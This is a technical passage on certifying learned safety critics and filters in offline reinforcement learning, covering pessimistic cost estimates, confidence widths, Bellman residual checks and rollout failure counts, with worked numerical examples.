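Training with an expectile leaves out unfamiliar actions. In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) instead generate such actions and train the critic to predict high costs for them. Their critic predicts a discounted sum of costs, so larger values are less safe, and reachability is used only to label the data.

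They first give each recorded state-action pair a feasibility score, the highest cost in the following steps of its trajectory, where a cost t steps ahead counts 0.95^t times its size. A score above 0.5 marks the pair as unsafe, which for costs of 1 means that a violation followed within about 14 steps. They then train a generative model to produce new pairs and a classifier to pick out the unsafe ones. To get unfamiliar pairs, they set the model's inputs outside the range in the data and keep the outputs that the model reconstructs badly. Finally, they fit the cost critic to the log under the constraint

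average of Q_c over the generated pairs ≥ ε_cost

where ε_cost is a chosen threshold. A matching constraint pushes the reward estimates of these pairs down.

The first of the paper's three propositions concerns the labels. If every cost is 0 or 1 and there is no discount, one minus the expected score is the probability that no violation follows. This is correct for the whole stretch of steps, but the paper's formula adds up the probabilities that individual steps are safe, which can total more than 1. The probability also describes the recorded behaviour, not the safest possible behaviour. With random transitions, each trajectory records only one outcome, so an action that causes a failure 10% of the time gets a score of 0 in nine records out of ten.

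Proposition 2 gives a weight λ on the constraint that is large enough to lift the cost estimates above the threshold. Write d_data and d_gen for the frequency of a pair in the log and among the generated pairs. The proof shows that each update adds (λ/2) × d_gen/d_data to the cost estimate, much as the first form of conservative Q-learning subtracts a penalty from a value. Because a policy's cost equals the immediate cost c plus γ times its expected cost from the next step on, the condition in the paper simplifies to

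λ ≥ 2 × the largest value of (d_data/d_gen) × ((1−γ)ε_cost − c)

or λ ≥ 0 if that value is negative. With exact averages over next states, the added term is never negative, so the critic would never understate the policy's cost for any pair in the log. But the proof has no term for sampling error, and an underestimated cost stays too low if the penalty is smaller than the error. For a pair that is missing from the log, d_data is zero and the formula for the update breaks down. In training, moreover, the program adjusts λ until the average over the generated pairs reaches the threshold. If ε_cost is 1, estimates of 0.2 and 1.8 satisfy the constraint, and the first pair still looks cheap.

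Proposition 3 states how low the reward threshold must be for every safe action to have a higher reward estimate than every unsafe one. It assumes that a violation follows any doomed state within a fixed number of steps, whatever the agent does. The paper states this assumption for deterministic transitions, and the result ranks reward estimates without bounding any cost.

On nine simulated tasks from DSRL, Tao and colleagues' method stayed within the cost limit every time, with an average normalised cost of 0.08 and an average reward of 0.72. They report an average cost of 0.25 and an average reward of 0.48 for the older method of Zheng and colleagues. The older method's higher average cost comes from one task, in which a four-legged robot runs along a track. Tao and colleagues measured a cost of 2.31 for it on that task, whereas Zheng and colleagues had reported 0.03 on a task of the same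 name. On the other eight tasks, the older method had the lower average cost, about 0.01 against 0.08. The newer method earned more reward on all nine, so the comparison shows a gain in performance more clearly than a gain in safety.

The results depended heavily on how many steps ahead the labels covered. When a pair counted as unsafe only if a violation was one step away, the policy for a simulated car driving in a circle had a cost of 2.40, over the limit of 1. Extending the labels to 14 steps reduced the cost to 0.02 and the reward from 1.03 to 0.67. These tests measure the cost of running the final policy. They do not compare the critic's estimates with the true costs of generated pairs, which are the pairs whose estimates the method raises.

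## Obtaining a bound that holds: confidence widths, residual checks and rollout tests

The training methods described so far push scores down, but a designer also needs to know whether a particular critic's scores lie below the true values. To support the claim that they do, the designer can subtract an allowance for sampling error from every update, measure how far the finished critic is from satisfying its Bellman equation, or run the system and count failures.

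### Subtracting a confidence width from every update

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, studied learning from a fixed log. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, estimates each action's value from the log and then subtracts a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. For the capped safety target, the update becomes

Q(s,a) = (1−γ)g(s) + γ × average of min{g(s), max over a' of Q(s',a')} − Γ(s,a)

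where the average runs over the recorded next states and Γ(s,a) is the penalty, or width. An action with few records gets a large width. If the log lacks an action entirely, the program can give it the lowest possible margin, which is never too high.

Write T̂ for this update without the width. It differs from the exact update T only because it uses the log's frequencies instead of the real probabilities. The converged critic satisfies Q = T̂Q − Γ. If the width is at least as large as the amount by which T̂Q exceeds TQ at every state and action, then

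Q = T̂Q − Γ ≤ TQ

This is the condition from the section on lower bounds, so Q is at or below both the exact solution and the exact score of the policy that follows Q.

Jin and colleagues work with sums of rewards over a fixed number of steps, but their argument carries over because the cap only changes the numbers that the program averages. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives their requirement on Γ. With a stated probability, the estimated update must differ from the true one by at most Γ at every state, action and step at once.

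Jin and colleagues also split the shortfall of a learned policy into several causes. One is spurious correlation, where a poorly covered action has good recorded outcomes by chance and the learned policy wrongly selects it. This is maximization bias in a fixed log, and it occurs even with a single decision. Valid confidence widths remove it. Another cause is that the log may not cover the best behaviour. Jin and colleagues prove for a class of linear models that no algorithm can remove this part of the shortfall.

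### The price of the width

In the four-action state, every action is worth −0.05 and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1. For all four lower bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, the designer can allow each bound a 1.25% chance of being too high. With Gaussian noise, this means subtracting a width of 2.24 standard deviations, or 0.224, from each estimate. An action then gets a non-negative score only if its estimate is too high by at least 0.274. This happens for at least one of the four actions in about 1% of data sets, compared with 77% without the width.

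The confidence width also makes the filter misclassify more safe states as unsafe. If all four actions are worth 0.1, the filter recognises the state as safe in only 36% of data sets, compared with more than 99.9% without the width. More data reduces both this error and the misclassification of unsafe states as safe.

| Transitions per action | Width | State worth −0.05 scored safe | State worth 0.1 scored safe |
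|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.224 | 1.2% | 36% |
| 64 | 0.112 | 0.2% | 87% |
| 256 | 0.056 | below 0.01% | above 99.9% |

These figures assume Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation. Hoeffding's inequality needs neither assumption, only independent samples within a known range R. The chance that an average of n samples exceeds its true mean by t or more is then at most e^(−2nt²/R²). For N state-action pairs and a total error probability of δ, this gives a width of

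R √( ln(N/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 pairs, targets between −1 and 1, and 95% confidence, 100 samples per pair give a width of about 0.45. A width of 0.05 takes about 7,900 samples per pair, or 7.9 million in all. The number of pairs affects the width much less than the number of samples per pair does. With a million pairs, 100 samples each would give a width of 0.58.

The program subtracts the width at every update, so the widths accumulate as the conservative penalty did. With γ = 0.99, the filter blocks a perfectly safe ledge with a margin of 0.5 unless Γ is at most 0.005. Reaching that width with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 790,000 records per action for the same 1,000 pairs. On a road that widens ahead, the accumulation stops once the next score exceeds the present margin even after the width is subtracted, because the cap then returns the present margin, as it does in the exact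 solution.

Much of this data requirement comes from the inequality. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls Hoeffding-style widths overly pessimistic because they use the whole range of possible outcomes, and recommends Bernstein-style widths, which depend on the variance. On the safe ledge, the recorded outcomes never vary, so a standard Bernstein inequality that uses the recorded variance needs only about 9,900 records per action, even though it keeps a small term for dangers the log may have missed.

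If the designer also knows that a slide is the only possible failure, about 2,000 records without a slide are enough to show, with the same confidence, that the slide probability is below the 0.5% at which the exact score reaches zero. This knowledge reduces the number of records needed by a factor of about 400.

The designer has to accept some restriction on the policy in any case. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a pessimistic policy avoids regions where the data are uninformative, even if their true value is high. For a robot, this can mean never using a safe manoeuvre because the data contain too few examples of it.

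### When the same data are used twice

Hoeffding's inequality applies to quantities fixed before the samples are drawn, but the pessimistic update averages scores that the program computed from the same log of samples. On the icy ledge, a run of lucky grips raises the ledge's score, and the program then averages that raised score over the same grips.

The claim Q ≤ Q* avoids this problem because the inequality can be applied to the exact solution Q*, which does not depend on the log. With the stated confidence, T̂Q* − Γ ≤ TQ* = Q* at every pair, so the pessimistic update raises no entry of Q*. Repeating the update starting from Q* gives a sequence that never increases and converges to the pessimistic critic, so Q ≤ Q*. The Hoeffding widths above are large enough for this argument.

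But as the example of the car in the bend showed, Q ≤ Q* does not protect a system that follows its own scores. Protecting such a system requires Q ≤ TQ, so the confidence width has to cover the critic that the log produced. This critic isn't known in advance, so the simplest proof covers every critic that the log could produce.

Such a proof can bound the error in the recorded frequencies themselves. Suppose each action can lead to at most b next states and, for every group of these states, the log overstates the probability of ending up in that group by at most t. Then, for any critic whose scores span a range R, the log overstates the expected next score by at most Rt. Excluding the empty group and the group of all states, there are 2^b − 2 groups, so the logarithm in the width becomes ln(N(2^b − 2)/δ). With 100 samples per pair, the width rises from 0.45 to 0.58 if b is 10. If an action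 can lead to any of 250 states, the width is 1.91, almost the full range.

Alternatively, the program can use new transitions for every update, so that the scores it averages never depend on the current samples. If all scores start at −1 and γ is 0.99, about 370 updates bring them within 0.05 of convergence. The log would then need 370 separate batches for each pair. The resulting bound applies to a policy that switches from one batch's critic to the next at each step.

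Jin and colleagues prove that their widths are valid for linear models, where the transition probabilities depend linearly on known features of the state and action. None of these arguments covers a general neural network on continuous states, so the designer can compute a width for one but has no proof that it is valid.

All the proofs also assume that the log satisfies a condition Jin and colleagues call compliance. The people who gathered the data may choose actions in any way, even adaptively, but the next state may depend only on the recorded state and action. A driving log can easily violate this condition. If drivers brake gently when they see ice and the recorded state does not include the ice, gentle braking will look more dangerous than it is, and hard braking will look safer. Collecting more records of the same kind would shrink the confidence widths without correcting these errors.

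### Ensemble spread as a width

Training several critics and using their disagreement as Γ avoids these calculations. But the disagreement may be smaller than the error, and on the icy ledge it is near zero when the log contains no slide.

Training each critic on a random resample of the log does not fix this. Any resample of 100 slide-free records is also slide-free, so the penalty disappears. If the log contains one slide, a resample of the same size misses it 37% of the time, so the critics disagree strongly and the penalty is large.

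In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a critic and a safety filter for a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They suggest ensembles only as a way to make the critic more accurate. They describe a favourable score as a practical estimate of safety, not a formal certificate, because of the discount and approximation errors.

### Checking a finished critic

A critic trained without confidence widths can still support a guarantee if the designer can bound its error afterwards. If no score is wrong by more than ε, every action that scores above ε has a positive exact score, so the filter can allow only those actions. They are safe by the critic's equation, but that equation can overstate safety because it discounts the future and averages over outcomes.

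Nobody can measure the error directly because the exact scores are unknown, but the designer may be able to measure the residual, TQ − Q. If the residual is at most ς in size everywhere, the contraction argument from the section on the cap bounds the error by ς/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, a residual of at most 0.001 everywhere guarantees only that the error is at most 0.1.

For a lower bound, only one direction matters. Suppose Q ≤ TQ + ς everywhere, and subtract c = ς/(1−γ) from every score. This lowers the update by at most γc, so

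Q − c ≤ TQ + ς − c ≤ T(Q − c) + γc + ς − c = T(Q − c)

The lowered critic meets the condition for a lower bound. Subtracting a constant does not change which action scores highest, so the bound also covers the policy that follows the original scores. On the icy ledge, a score of 0.5 for an action without recorded slides violated the condition by 0.015. The correction is therefore 1.5. It lowers the score to −1, well below the true −0.25, so the filter blocks the action.

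*Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* reports a residual check on a double integrator. Its critic estimates a discounted cost that is negative while the position is within 0.5 of the origin and zero elsewhere, so a negative value means the system can reach this band. The researchers exported the critic, a network with two hidden layers of 40 units, as an exact formula. The solver dReal then searched all positions and velocities between −2.5 and 2.5 for a point where the residual of the continuous-time equation exceeds 0.1. It found none, up to a numerical precision of 10⁻⁸.

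At the discount rate used in this experiment, the paper's theorem bounds the value error by 0.1 when the residual is 0.1. The theorem also requires a bound on the mismatch at the boundary, but the reported check covers only the residual. A separate numerical solution differed from the network by about 0.01, so the critic's actual error is probably much smaller than the theorem's bound.

An error of 0.1 is large for this problem because no exact value is below −0.5. A more basic limitation is that the theorem cannot identify any state here from which the band is unreachable. It shows that the system can reach the band from every state that scores below −0.1 and cannot reach it from any state that scores above 0.1. But the exact value is never positive, so a critic with an error of at most 0.1 never scores above 0.1. A smaller tolerance would not change this. If the band were a failure set,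 a safety filter would need to identify the states that cannot reach it.

The check requires known dynamics without randomness, and the paper leaves random systems to future work.

### Why one next state cannot measure the residual

Under random transitions, the residual contains an average over next states. A program can compute this average if it has the transition probabilities. If it has just one recorded next state, it can compare Q(s,a) only with the target y.

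On the icy road, the exact score of braking is −0.8, and the two possible targets are 1.0 and −2.6. The residual on a single record is therefore +1.8 or −1.8, although the true residual is zero, so the exact critic would fail a check with a tolerance of 0.001. A wrong critic that scores braking at 1.0 would pass the same check on a record where the tyres gripped, because its residual there is zero.

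If the designer samples two independent next states from the same state and action, the product of their residuals equals the square of the true residual on average, because the noise in the two is independent. The designer still needs many such pairs. Measuring the residual on the icy road with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 3.2 million draws from a single state and action, which only a simulator can provide.

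These numbers apply to the equation that averages after capping. In the form Rao and colleagues use, single-sample targets are too low on average, so the residuals would be biased.

### A threshold that allows for error

If every score the filter uses is within ε of its exact value, a stricter threshold excludes all unsafe states and actions. *Safe Score Matching* proves this in the cost convention, where the threshold moves from 0 to −ε. The proof only adds ε to the score, so it would work for any exact solution, including one that averages over random next states. With that averaging, however, a favourable exact score would no longer show that the system stays safe. The paper's analysis assumes deterministic transitions.

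The paper explains that it is hard to know when such a bound holds for a critic that learns from changing data. Its experiments keep the threshold at zero. Zhang and colleagues also include a margin in their filter but do not derive its size from an error bound.

*Safe Score Matching* also analyzes the search for the safest action, which scores K candidate actions instead of all of them. For a fixed critic, this limited search can make a state look less safe but never safer, because the best of a few candidates cannot beat the best of all actions. The paper warns that this guarantee does not extend to the learned critic, because training uses the same limited search in its targets. In a simulated quadrotor test, increasing K from 8 to 32 eliminated the observed violations but made flight less accurate, even though a larger K makes the search less cautious for a fixed critic.

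### Counting failures in test runs

A rollout test runs the complete system and counts failures instead of relying on the critic's scores. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of no failures in N independent runs is (1−p)^N. For N = 1,500 and p = 0.2%, this is about 5%. Therefore, 1,500 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below about 0.2%.

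This calculation needs no assumption about the network or the equation it learned. It accounts for random transitions because each run has its own outcomes. Its weakness is that bounding the rate of rare failures takes many runs. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure.

The formula extends to tests with some failures. Zhang and colleagues report that a walking humanoid stayed out of protected areas in 99.95% of 4,096 simulated trajectories. That is two failures, so the failure probability is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence.

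The bound applies only to the tested conditions. In a harder task, which began with a push to the robot, the method's safety rate was 85.45%. The paper's tests on a physical robot were demonstrations without failure statistics, so the 0.15% figure applies only to the simulator.

The safety rate also depends on the task policy, even when the filter stays the same. On a double integrator, Zhang and colleagues kept their trained filter and trained a new task policy through it. The average safety rate was 99.98%, compared with 100% for the original pair. It fell to 97.52% when they trained the task policy without the filter in the loop. A designer who replaces the task policy therefore has to repeat the test.

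### Testing a learned safe set

A rollout test can also examine the set of states that a critic marks as safe. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, fix such a set, draw N independent states from it, and run the learned policy from each one. If k runs fail, they choose ε so that

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N,i) ε^i (1−ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

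where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if each run fails with probability ε. With confidence 1−β, at most a fraction ε of the set is then unsafe. The fraction refers to the distribution from which they drew the states.

An earlier method by the same researchers allowed no failures. It raised the critic's threshold until every sampled state above it was safe, so a few badly scored states could eliminate much of the set. They compared the two methods on a nine-dimensional problem in which three simulated cars must avoid each other. Accepting some failures increased the volume of the certified set from 0.56 to 0.81, while the guaranteed safe fraction fell only from 99.999% to 99.974%. They used β = 10⁻¹⁶, which makes the chance of an unrepresentative sample negligible. At that β, guaranteeing 99.999% safety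 requires about 3.7 million runs with no failures.

Lin and Bansal also prove that split conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set error limits on a model's predictions, reduces to the same kind of calculation. Choosing one method over the other therefore does not strengthen the guarantee.

Their systems have no random transitions, so a single run shows whether the policy is safe from a given state. When transitions are random, one run is not enough. If 1,500 runs all finish without a failure, every state in the set could still have a 0.2% risk, or 0.2% of the states could lead to certain failure. The bound on the overall failure probability holds in both cases, but the test cannot distinguish between them. To estimate the risk from one particular state, a designer has to start many runs there.

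Maximization bias can also return when a designer chooses which result to report. Suppose a designer trains ten policies that each fail in 0.2% of runs, tests each of them 1,500 times, and keeps the one with the fewest failures. Each policy has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is about 40%. Testing the chosen policy again on new runs avoids this problem, as does a stricter confidence level that accounts for the number of candidates. With β = 10⁻¹⁶, even a choice among 1,000 thresholds fixed in advance leaves a total error probability of at most 10⁻¹³.

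Uniform sampling can also underestimate how often the system enters unsafe states, because the system visits some states more than others. Suppose 0.026% of a certified set is unsafe, as the guarantee for the three cars allows, and all the unsafe states lie in a band near the boundary that makes up 1% of the set. Then 2.6% of the band is unsafe. A task policy that earns more reward near the boundary will visit the band far more than 1% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' double integrator test, the trained system moved along the boundary of the safe set because the highest rewards lay outside it. Test states should therefore come from runs of the filtered system, in proportion to how often it visits them.
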